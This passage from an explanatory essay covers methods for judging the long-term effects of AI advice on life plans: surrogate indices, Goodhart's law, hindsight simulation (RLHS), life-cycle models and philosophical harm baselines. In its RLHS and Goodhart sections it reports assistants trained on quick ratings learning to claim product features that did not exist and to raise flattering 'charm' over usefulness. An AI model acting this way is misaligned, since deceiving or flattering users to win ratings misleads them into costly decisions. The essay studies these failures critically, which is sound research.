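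Researchers most need the method when no one in either sample has both a record of the help and a late outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the data then cannot contradict the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability, which makes them hard to defend. Researchers have still used the index and a closely related method to estimate how free tuition affects college completion and how a monitoring technology affects farmers' revenue in Paraguay (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022, *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*). To test how accurate such estimates are, researchers have to hide the known late results of a trial and see whether the index can recover them.

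### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A lottery in the late 1980s put 4,405 people in Riverside County into the programme and 1,040 into a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

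The researchers hid Riverside's late results and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. They then compared the index with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the effect seen so far will last:

| Quarters of early data | Effect seen so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
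| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came within 0.3 points of the actual long-term effect. The effect measured over those six quarters was nearly twice as large as the long-term effect, because the programme's advantage faded over the years. The index accounts for this fading because it reflects how often early jobs lasted in the other counties.

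The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting nine years for the actual results. Athey and colleagues report that its standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty due to chance, were 35% smaller. This is because much of what happens to people in nine years has nothing to do with the programme, and a prediction from early outcomes leaves out most of that noise.

The success is real but easy to overstate. The late outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so it already included the six early quarters used to predict it. The researchers could also tell that six quarters were enough because they had the actual late result. Evaluators without it might have stopped after two quarters and reported half the real effect.

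Athey and colleagues also used the hidden data to test their assumptions. With six quarters of early outcomes, they found no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate was still close, perhaps because a gap that is the same for helped and unhelped people cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

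### Larger errors in other trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise more broadly, on nine trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa that had followed people for 5 to 20 years after help such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is about half of the average true effect of 0.105.

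There are two possible reasons why the predictions understated the effect of the help. One is that some of the help worked through things nobody had measured early, such as social and emotional skills. The other is that the predictions were too close to the average. Statistical models tend to produce such predictions when there is a lot of uncertainty about people, which makes helped and unhelped people look more alike than they will turn out to be.

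An index that predicted individuals' late outcomes more accurately was not clearly better at estimating the effect of help. An early measure can predict very well who will succeed even if it plays no part in how help works. An evaluator therefore should not trust an early measure as a surrogate just because it is highly correlated with late success.

The case closest to Ana's is Job Corps, an American programme that trains disadvantaged young people. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, used earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict results in the fourth. In the trial, the offer of a place raised fourth-year earnings by $15.30 a week and the share of weeks worked by 2.87 percentage points. The surrogate index gave $7.05 and 0.80 points, less than half of each actual effect, even though the prediction was for only one year ahead.

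Hung and Chen think the reason is that trainees give up earnings while they study. In ordinary data, young people who earn little one year tend to earn little the next, often because they have fewer skills or more problems. Low earnings therefore lower a person's score on the index, even if she earns little because she is in class. An index built from the records of office clerks would underestimate Ana's prospects for the same reason.

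Their remedy uses two background facts, whether someone had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language, as indirect evidence of ability and motivation. Its estimates of $16.43 and 3.50 points were much nearer the truth, but their margins of error were wide enough to include the ordinary index's estimates. The method also still assumes that the early outcomes capture every way training works.

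The index can overstate the true effect, although Bernard and colleagues suggest that evaluators could treat it as a reasonable lower bound. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how an early success can attract further investment. Suppose hospitals used to offer paid placements to students who passed their first year. The placements helped those students qualify, but in the old records the whole gain appears to come from passing. If hospitals no longer offer placements, an index built on those records will overstate the gain from passing.

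### The surrogate paradox

The worst error is to get the direction of the effect wrong. Help can improve an early measure (the surrogate) that is associated with better late results, yet make the late results worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Suppose an assistant writes first drafts of Ana's essays during her training. Her satisfaction with the course rises by 0.5 units. Satisfied students are likelier to keep going, so each unit of satisfaction adds 0.2 to her late result. But she gets less practice at writing and reasoning for herself, and this loss of skill takes 0.3 off the same result. An evaluator who has measured only satisfaction calculates

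predicted effect = 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10

while the true effect is

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.20

The evaluator's numbers are all correct, but the index lacks a measure of skill, such as a test after one year that students take without the assistant. Including that test would show the loss.

A hidden common cause can produce the same reversal without any loss of skill. Students with savings may be both more satisfied and more likely to finish, so in the records each extra unit of satisfaction goes with a 0.2 higher probability of finishing. If satisfaction itself makes students slightly complacent and lowers that probability by 0.1 per unit, then raising satisfaction by 0.5 units appears to add 0.10 but actually subtracts 0.05. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that online services could be misled in this way by a change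 that makes people use a product more now but drives them away later.

The best evidence on how often short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs comes from companies that run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of them thought that such reversals are rare, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting reading.

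*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) supports using early measures in place of late results. In experiments at Netflix, the surrogate index and the actual two-month result led to the same statistical verdict about 95% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no clear effect. Always answering "no clear effect" without looking at the data would therefore have been right about 79% of the time.

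The workshop's exceptions matter more for advice. Some involve the quality of what people see. Facebook removed several quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Low-quality posts attract attention at once, while people take longer to tire of them. Advice may be more like this than like a change in the layout of a film menu, because people often can't judge its quality until they have acted on it.

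These platforms also have an easier task than an evaluator of life plans, because their early and late outcomes are usually the same kind of thing, such as use of the service, measured a few months apart.

### When the surrogate becomes the target

A surrogate that predicts the late result today may stop predicting it once people try to improve the surrogate itself. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

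Selection alone weakens the link between ratings and usefulness. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its charm, which vary independently and to the same extent across the answers an assistant might give. Among answers that score 4 points above average, usefulness will on average account for 2 points and charm for the other 2. A company that picks the highest-rated answers still gets more useful ones, but the gain in usefulness is only half what the ratings suggest.

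The second stage is worse, because developers who train a model to score well will find whatever raises the score most easily. If charm is easier to produce than usefulness, later versions will gain mostly charm, and the old relationship between ratings and results will no longer hold for them. If charm also does harm, for instance by making Ana less likely to check whether her course leads to a licence, higher ratings can come to indicate worse advice.

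Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform company that might find that people who are active seven days after a change also tend to be active after sixty. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise seven-day activity without the interest that used to connect it to sixty-day activity. Similarly, Athey and colleagues point out that clicks on advertisements predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but not when a company switches to clickbait.

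Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates, because clickbait raises clicks more easily than it raises time spent on the seller's website. The same reasoning applies to schools that teach to one test. But a developer who trains on all the surrogates can eventually exploit all of them. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping at least one early measure, such as a test of what people can do without the assistant, out of training. If the measures used in training keep rising while the reserved one stays flat, they are probably becoming worse predictors of the late result.

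### Giving different plans a common score

The surrogate index needs a late outcome that means the same thing for everyone. Employment is such an outcome for job training, but life plans have no equivalent, because registering as a nurse is success for Ana and irrelevant to someone who wants to bring up children in the country or finish a novel. An evaluator could limit the study to people who share an aim, but for most aims there would be few of them.

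Goal attainment scaling offers a way round this. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate community mental health programmes, whose patients also wanted very different things. Before the help begins, someone writes down each person's goals and describes five possible results for each, from −2 (much worse than expected) through 0 (as expected) to +2 (much better than expected). Ana's scale for her main goal might be:

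| Score | Where Ana is after five years |
|---|---|
| −2 | Never started a nursing course |
| −1 | Started but left without qualifying |
| 0 | Qualified, still looking for a nursing job |
| +1 | Working as a nurse |
| +2 | Working as a nurse in the specialty she wanted |

Suppose her second goal is to keep enough free time to look after her mother, and that the first goal matters twice as much to her. If w is the weight of a goal and x its score, the usual formula for the overall result is

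T = 50 + 10 × Σwx / √(0.7 × Σw² + 0.3 × (Σw)²)

where Σ means "add up over all the goals". The 0.3 is an assumed correlation between a person's scores on different goals. The formula makes 50 the score of someone who does exactly as well as expected, and would give a standard deviation of about 10 if the assumptions behind it held. If Ana scores +1 on nursing and −1 on free time, Σwx is 2 − 1 = 1, the square root is about 2.5, and T is about 54. She did slightly better than expected overall.

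A novelist can also score 54, so researchers can compare the average scores of helped and unhelped people even though their plans all differ. They could also use T as the late outcome in a surrogate index, once they had an observational sample of people who wrote such scales years ago and have since reported how their plans turned out.

But the score measures success relative to expectations, so whoever sets the expectations can influence it. A cautious adviser who describes modest results as "expected" will appear to do better than an ambitious one. If people write their scales before a lottery decides who gets help, easy and hard goals will be spread evenly between the groups. If an assistant helps write the scales, its own clients may get easier goals.

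A score of 54 also doesn't mean the same thing for everybody. The formula counts all steps as equal, but the step from −1 to 0 may change one person's life and hardly affect another's. An average of such scores measures how far people met their own expectations, not how much they benefited.

Changed plans cause the most trouble. If Ana learns about night shifts and sensibly decides against nursing before she enrols, she scores −2 on a goal she no longer has. But if she is allowed to rewrite the scale, an assistant could improve her score by persuading her to want less.

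### Putting limits on the error

For help that works through unmeasured routes, an evaluator can replace the single estimate with a range. Suppose that, among people with the same background and early outcomes, the help changes the late result by at most c, in either direction. If comparability holds, the true average effect must satisfy

index − c ≤ true effect ≤ index + c

Athey and colleagues prove a somewhat sharper version of this. In the essay example, the index is +0.10. An evaluator who is confident that unmeasured routes shift the effect by at most 0.05 can conclude that it lies between +0.05 and +0.15, so the help is beneficial. An evaluator who thinks they could shift it by as much as 0.3 gets a range from −0.20 to +0.40, which includes the true effect but doesn't show whether the assistant helped or harmed.

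The limit c has to come from outside the early data, for example from experiments on how much skill people lose when an assistant writes for them. Without any such limit, the range can be very wide. For the Californian programme, Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption and relied only on the fact that a person is either employed or not. Six quarters of data were then consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. The precise estimate of 6.1 therefore depended on the surrogacy assumption as well as the data.

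Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, work out the range of possible late effects in another way. They ask how strongly the help and the late outcome might still be connected among people with the same background and early outcomes. If researchers knew that connection exactly, they could correct the index and recover the true effect. Otherwise, they can calculate every late effect that remains possible. It is often useful for an evaluator to ask how strong the connection would have to be to mean that an apparent benefit was really a harm.

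### A library of tested surrogates

Athey and colleagues think the best way forward is for researchers to build a shared record of which early measures have matched late results for which kinds of help. If six quarters of employment data worked for many job-training programmes, an evaluator could use them for the next one with some confidence. Failures would be just as useful. Evaluators could learn from Moving to Opportunity not to rely on test scores after five years, and from the Cambridge-Somerville study not to rely on counsellors' impressions.

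Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, use 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company, to predict late effects from early ones. The ordinary index is based on whether people with good early outcomes also have good late ones. Their method instead finds past changes whose early effects resembled those of the new one, and predicts that the new effect will develop as those did. This suits an evaluator better, because an evaluator needs to know whether help that improves the early measure also improves the late one.

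The DoorDash data also gave Hartog and colleagues a reason to abandon the usual assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, the effects of a change would follow the same pattern over time as the outcomes themselves, but they found clear evidence of different patterns. For about 77% of the measures they tested, the most similar past experiments also followed a significantly different pattern from the rest, so the evaluator's choice of experiments from the library matters. The researchers' method predicted effects at day 55 from the first 20 days better than rival methods that used the same summary data. They could not compare it with the full surrogate index, which requires records of individual users.

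Such a library has its own gaps. The workshop's experts agreed that a surrogate usually works only for experiments of the same type, and that most organisations have too few long experiments to learn from. Companies also tend to stop clearly harmful experiments early, so their records contain little about how harm develops, which is a serious problem for anyone worried about the surrogate paradox. The experts concluded that there is "simply no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment.

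Evaluators of life-plan advice could start with existing long trials of job training, mentoring and tuition grants. But they may learn little from those trials about how an AI assistant could do harm, since an assistant, unlike a tutor or careers adviser, might write a student's essays every night. To add a trial of AI advice, researchers would have to assign the advice by lottery, measure unaided skill as well as satisfaction in the first year or two, and follow the same people until their plans had time to succeed or fail.

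## Can a simulated future replace the wait?

Even with a good surrogate, an evaluator has to wait a year or two for the early results. If a computer could simulate the next fifteen years of Ana's life under each piece of advice, a company could judge the advice on the day the assistant gave it. Researchers have tried two versions of this idea. In one, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In the other, economists enter the advice into a mathematical model of a whole working life.

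### Rating advice with simulated hindsight

When Ana rates a conversation as soon as it ends, she can only rate the results she expects from the advice, and the assistant has just influenced those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings therefore teaches an assistant to make people too hopeful.

They distinguish the foresight value of a conversation from its hindsight value. Let y be a possible result and u(y) how good it would be for Ana. Then

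foresight value = Σ P_Ana(y) × u(y)

hindsight value = Σ P_sim(y) × u(y)

where each sum runs over all possible results. P_Ana(y) is the probability Ana gives to a result after the conversation. P_sim(y) is the probability a simulator gives to it, once she has decided what to do. The simulator does not see the conversation. The assistant's words can therefore change Ana's decision, but not the simulator's prediction of what will follow from it.

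Suppose finishing a nursing course is worth 10 units to Ana, dropping out is worth −10, and her real chance of finishing is 60%. Enrolling is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If the assistant tells her the chance is 90% and she believes it, the foresight value rises to 8, so the assistant gets a much better rating for exaggerating. An accurate simulator gives 2 whatever the assistant told her. Her colleague Marco has a real chance of only 30%, which makes enrolling worth −4. If the assistant is honest, he stays at the office, for a value of 0. If it exaggerates, he enrols, and the assistant's rating is higher than for honesty under foresight but lower under hindsight.

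Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) puts this into practice. In the main experiments, a language model played the customer and also acted as the simulator:

1. The customer, who has a fixed requirement, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. The simulator produces the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The customer goes through this at two shops and then, knowing the outcomes, picks the one with the better service.
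5. The researchers train the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons, much as in ordinary RLHF.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the assistant on choices the customer made before learning the outcomes.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

In the shopping experiment, the assistant had a full list of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

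With Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, ordinary RLHF raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Hindsight training led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher true utility (0.18). In experiments on restaurant recommendations and online courses, ordinary RLHF also raised satisfaction as true utility fell, and hindsight training raised true utility.

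The researchers then tested two trained versions of a slightly newer model on 200 people, who made imaginary shopping decisions. Each person rated the assistant right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone rated the assistant a second time.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
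|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a company that relies on quick ratings, because such a company could not have told the two assistants apart. The drop in the second row is good evidence that people will revise a rating once they learn that an assistant misled them.

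But the outcomes in these experiments were prices and features that the experimenters had listed before the conversation began. Even in the course-advice experiment, which sounds close to Ana's case, the outcomes were things like whether a course offered a certificate or career services. Nobody simulated whether a student finished the course or found work afterwards. Hindsight training could well stop an assistant from wrongly telling Ana that a course leads to a nursing licence, since whether it does is also a listed fact, but no list includes whether she will be glad in fifteen years that she became a nurse.

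For long-term results, the simulation must also run far enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping early. Suppose each year of a life scores between 0 and 1, and each year counts for γ times as much as the year before. If the simulation stops after N years, it can misstate the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 8.1 after one year and 1.9 after fifteen, on a scale where a whole future is worth at most 10. A one-year simulation could therefore miss most of what matters. On Rawls's view that distant years count in full, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that the years the evaluator sees are simulated accurately.

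### A whole working life in a model

Economists already use life-cycle models to judge mortgages, pension funds and student loans. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used one to judge GPT-5.2's advice on saving and investing.

In their model, a simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings, retires at 65 and dies by 90. Each year the person decides how much to spend and where to invest the rest. Chance then determines pay, job loss and investment returns, at rates based on American data. The best possible plan is the one with the highest expected value of

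Σ β^t × u(c_t)

where c_t is spending in year t, and u(c_t) is the satisfaction it brings, with each extra dollar adding less than the last. The discount factor β sets how much later years count. At 1 they count in full, and below 1 they count for less.

To find out what people would really ask, the researchers had 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice. For each year of each simulated life, they picked a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's. In their example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and some money set aside for fun. A second model converts this advice into amounts, with $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save. The researchers then draw the year's pay rise and investment returns at random to get the person's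 finances at 27, and repeat the process.

The advice got the basics right. More than a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings, but almost everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had passed that amount by age 30. Nearly all of these simulated savers also held shares, mostly in diversified funds, and reduced the proportion they held in shares after about 45. Choukhmane and colleagues had thought a general-purpose assistant might simply tell people what they wanted to hear.

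The simulation also exposed faults that nobody would notice in a single answer. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice led them to cut spending by about as much, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. In the model's best plan, spending barely falls. The researchers could find this fault without waiting for anyone to lose a job or relying on customer satisfaction.

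Another of their criticisms depends on what the person values. The researchers had to set β at 1.034 to make the model's best plan match the advice. Leaving aside the risk of dying, satisfaction in thirty years then counts 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today, which is more patient than even Rawls recommends. They call this unrealistic, but suggest that the assistant's high savings targets might suit people who usually save less than they are told to, and that wanting to leave money to one's children, which the model ignores, would be a reason to save more. When the researchers wrote a more detailed request themselves, the estimate of β fell to 0.99.

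Choukhmane and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of following advice, not of receiving it. Their simulated people follow the advice every year for life, which real people don't do. The model also covers only money. Using it to judge the advice Ana got would require adding retraining as an option and finding good evidence on how retraining changes the pay of clerks like her. Even then, it would give no weight to her night shifts or the time she wants for her mother.

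### Can a computer simulate what advice changes?

A language model can fill in the parts of a life that an economic model leaves out, but it may fill them in incorrectly. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the recorded lives of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey, covering events such as jobs, marriages, illnesses and deaths, and tested it on about 13,000 others. Given the start of a life, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the type and the person's age 35.3% of the time. The best rival method got both right 15.0% of the time.

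The simulated lives also reproduced broad patterns, such as the fall in women's incomes after the birth of a child. But the model generates one future at a time, with no reliable estimate of how likely it is. Liu and colleagues say it needs such estimates before anyone uses it for decisions about individuals. If a simulation showed Ana happily working on a ward at 45, she still wouldn't know whether this happens to nine in ten people like her or one in ten.

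More data may not solve this. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports that hundreds of life outcomes could be hard to predict even with detailed information about people over many years, and that complex methods did little better than a simple one.

However, an evaluator needs only the average effect of the advice on people like Ana, not an exact forecast of her life. A simulator can produce very realistic lives and still get this effect wrong. One reason is confounding. In the German records, people who retrained at 30 may have been more determined to begin with.

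Recent tests suggest that this gap between realism and accuracy is common. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares simulated answers with real social science experiments. It finds that the similarity between simulated and real answers only weakly predicts whether the simulation gets an intervention's effect right. Adjusting the instructions to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate.

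*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) tests "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people. GPT-5.4 received about 127,000 characters of information on each person and predicted how that person would respond in two experiments on how a choice is presented, one about organ donation and one about green energy. Its estimates of the effects were substantially biased in both. These were single decisions, which should be far easier to simulate than fifteen years of someone's life.

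Simulations may also miss the worst outcomes. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compares survey answers about life satisfaction with the predictions of six recent models. The predictions largely kept the pattern across income groups but varied much less than the real answers. If a simulator makes the same mistake about nursing, it could get the average right and still miss the minority who end up miserable, a possibility Ana would want to know about before she resigns.

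### Do simulated people judge as real people do?

Hindsight training also requires a judgment of the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues mostly used a language model for this, and checked it against people in ten shopping scenarios. The model preferred the same shop as most people in all ten, and its decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But it is easy to judge a purchase as bad when the television lacks a feature the buyer required.

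Simulated customers are less convincing in longer tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers dealing with the same AI service agent on 165 tasks. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real people, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave higher ratings than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so better models may not fix this.

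*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulated customers also represented speakers of Indian English and African American English less accurately than other speakers. An assistant trained on simulated reactions could therefore serve some groups worse without its developers noticing.

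Developers can test a simulated user before relying on it, but the tests can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users. Three existing sets of tests each caught only five or six. When the researchers told simulated users to approve broken work, the tests' combined scores rose. That fault would ruin hindsight training, because an evaluator that approves of any outcome gives the assistant no reason to avoid bad ones. The researchers' own tests caught all ten faults, but they had designed those tests with such faults in mind.

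None of these studies covers the hardest judgment, which is how Ana would feel about her life at 45. Somebody has to choose whether the simulated Ana has the values she holds at 30 or those she would grow into.

### Does an imperfect simulator still keep an assistant honest?

Liang and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They argue that although the simulator can be wrong, its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. They tested this by using the small assistant model as its own simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, but true utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for ordinary training.

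I think the reply is right about Ana and wrong about Marco. Ana will enrol whatever the assistant says, so exaggerating her chances earns it no extra reward, even if the simulator is inaccurate. Marco will enrol only if the assistant exaggerates. Suppose the simulator wrongly puts his chance of finishing at 70%. It then values enrolling at +4 and staying at the office at 0, so training rewards whatever gets him to enrol, including a false promise. In reality, enrolling loses him 4 units on average. Training therefore rewards any false hope that leads people to do something the simulator overrates, though it no longer rewards false hope in itself.

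*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. When an AI system can vary its behaviour freely, a simulator that does not rank every way of behaving exactly as reality does must rank some pair of them the wrong way round. Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead a system can safely plan with an imperfect simulator. Suppose again that each year of life scores between 0 and 1, and that we tolerate reversals worth up to one full year. If the simulator's probabilities for the next year are off by at most δ, the formula simplifies to

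safe horizon = 1 + 1/√δ years

An error of 4 percentage points (δ = 0.04) gives 6 years, and an error of 1 point gives 11. To cover Ana's fifteen years, the error could be no more than about half a point in any year and any situation. This is a worst case, and training might never produce the behaviour that causes the reversal. But a method that works for televisions may still fail for careers, because small errors have many more years to accumulate.

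A simulator also can't correct mistakes that it shares with the assistant. If both learned from the same articles to expect that hospitals will always need more nurses, the simulated Ana will find a job every time. The assistant isn't lying to her, so removing its incentive to lie doesn't help.

Hindsight training can miss mistakes even in a shopping task. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended one for $950 and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The simulated outcome showed only that the purchased machine had the right racks, so the customer was satisfied. An evaluator who sees one simulated future for Ana could likewise approve of a good course without learning of a better one.

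For now, simulated hindsight seems most useful for advice whose results depend on facts that someone can look up, and life-cycle models for finding mistakes in financial advice. Before anyone relies on a simulator for other parts of a life plan, they should test it on long trials whose results are already known, as Athey and colleagues did with the surrogate index. One serious test would be to predict, from the families' situation in the 1990s, how Moving to Opportunity would affect younger children and teenagers. But a language model may have been trained on the published results, so a fair test needs trials whose late results nobody has published yet.

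## With what should the helped life be compared?

Someone with a perfect simulator of Ana's life would still have to choose a baseline, because she could have gone without the assistant's advice in several ways. Philosophers have mostly debated this choice in connection with harm, but nearly all of their arguments apply to benefit too.

### The counterfactual comparative account

The most widely held view is the counterfactual comparative account. As Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, states it, an event benefits someone if and only if she would otherwise have been worse off on balance, and harms her if and only if she would otherwise have been better off. Each part of the definition matters:

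- *An event.* We judge one event or action, such as a single answer from the assistant, and not the helper's character.
- *On balance.* Someone who saves your life but breaks your leg in the process harms you in one respect and benefits you overall.
- *Better or worse off.* This usually means over a whole life, which explains how death can harm people. It deprives them of good years.
- *Otherwise.* We compare what happened with what would have happened, and not with how things were before. A doctor can benefit a dying patient whose pain gets worse, if it would have got worse still without the treatment.
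- *If and only if.* Nothing else counts. Ana's gratitude matters only so far as it makes her life go better.

Philosophers usually explain "otherwise" in terms of the nearest possible world, a complete way things could have gone in which the event is missing and everything else differs as little as possible from what happened.

In the earlier comparison of Ana's options, nursing left her 30 units better off after fifteen years than the office job would have, and bookkeeping left her 12 units better off. Suppose the assistant's advice led her into nursing, but the best adviser in town knew of a bursary that would have halved the cost of her training years and left her 45 units better off.

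| What Ana would have had instead | Her total at year 15 | Effect of the assistant's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, so she stays at the office | 0 | +30 |
| A colleague's advice to try bookkeeping | +12 | +18 |
| The best adviser's help | +45 | −15 |

The same answer benefits Ana by 30 units or by 18, or harms her by 15, depending on the row. The phrase "if the advice had not occurred" doesn't specify a single row. This is a problem for a defender of the account, who would reply that only the row describing what would really have happened can be correct.

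### Silent, absent or slightly different

Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, sets out three readings of the phrase that the philosopher Alastair Norcross distinguishes. Applied to Ana, they are:

- The helper does nothing. She types her question and no answer comes.
- The helper isn't there. She has no assistant, so she may ask someone else.
- The helper does whatever is closest to what it actually did. She gets a slightly different answer.

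Norcross and Eggleston reject the closest alternative as a baseline because it makes the verdict depend too much on the helper's character. Norcross imagines a bad-tempered basketball coach who chokes a woman for irritating him. On this baseline, choking her counts as a benefit if he would otherwise have attacked her more violently. Similarly, an excellent adviser does harm by giving good advice if the adviser's next idea would have been even better. The baseline has another problem with language models, which usually generate text partly at random. The closest alternative to an assistant's answer may be the same advice in other words, so hardly any single answer would make a difference.

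The silent and absent baselines often agree, but they give different answers when one helper takes the place of another. In another of Norcross's examples, a woman can press any of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Button 0 spares a victim all pain, each higher number brings more, and pressing nothing leaves him in slightly worse pain than button 99 does. She presses 99. Eggleston accepts that she benefits the victim, though choosing that button is monstrous. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (Norcross, 2025) adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 but wandered off on seeing her at the controls. The victim would then have suffered slightly more under the silent baseline, where she is there but presses nothing, and not at all under the absent baseline, where she never comes.

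A mediocre assistant could affect Ana in the same way. Its advice may be better than no advice and still leave her worse off, because without the assistant she would have booked an hour with a good careers adviser. An evaluator who compares the assistant's advice only with no advice will miss this.

We could also compare the help with the best that the helper could have given. Carlson considers a version of this proposal and finds it too demanding. By this standard, someone who gives a stranger $1,000 out of kindness harms her if he could have given $2,000, and the winner of the second prize in a huge lottery is harmed because she could have won the first. An assistant would likewise harm almost everyone it advised, because its answer could almost always have been better. Carlson also thinks the standard is arbitrary, since we could equally well say that only the worst option harms and all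 the others benefit.

### The friend who was about to say the same

Suppose a friend of Ana's, a nurse, was going to ring that evening and recommend the same course, but said nothing about it because Ana had already enrolled on the assistant's advice. Ana's life would have gone equally well without the assistant, so on the counterfactual account its advice did not benefit her, even though she acted on it.

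Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces a result before a backup cause can. Carlson gives a case with an even stranger verdict. You invite someone to a party, which she greatly enjoys, but without your invitation she would have gone to a concert and enjoyed it more. On the counterfactual account, you have harmed her.

In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Justin Klocksiem replies that the right comparison varies with the context. Carlson discusses one of Klocksiem's examples, in which a man breaks a victim's legs, and a would-be murderer finds the victim already injured and leaves him alone. If the attacker didn't know about the murderer, we may compare the injury with nobody attacking the victim, and it was a harm. If he broke the legs to save the victim's life, we should compare it with the murder, and it was a benefit. Carlson objects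 that whether someone suffers a harm should depend mainly on what happens to that person, not on what the attacker knew or intended.

In cases of overdetermination, both causes operate. Suppose the assistant and a careers adviser each told Ana about the course on the same day, and either would have been enough. She would still have enrolled if only one of them had told her, so by the counterfactual comparison neither benefited her. Yet if neither had told her, she would have stayed at the office. Derek Parfit suggested that in such cases the acts harm or benefit someone together, and Neil Feit has developed the idea. On this view, the benefit belongs to the smallest group of events without which she would have been worse off, here the two conversations.

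That works well for the two advisers but less well for the friend. Ana would be worse off only if we removed both the assistant's advice and the friend's readiness to call, so the friend belongs to the group that benefited her, even though the friend told her nothing.

### Harming and failing to benefit

The account also seems to imply harm where there is none. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on this account Batman's decision harms him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. If the assistant knows of a bursary and doesn't mention it, we could likewise say that it harmed the person or that it merely failed to benefit them.

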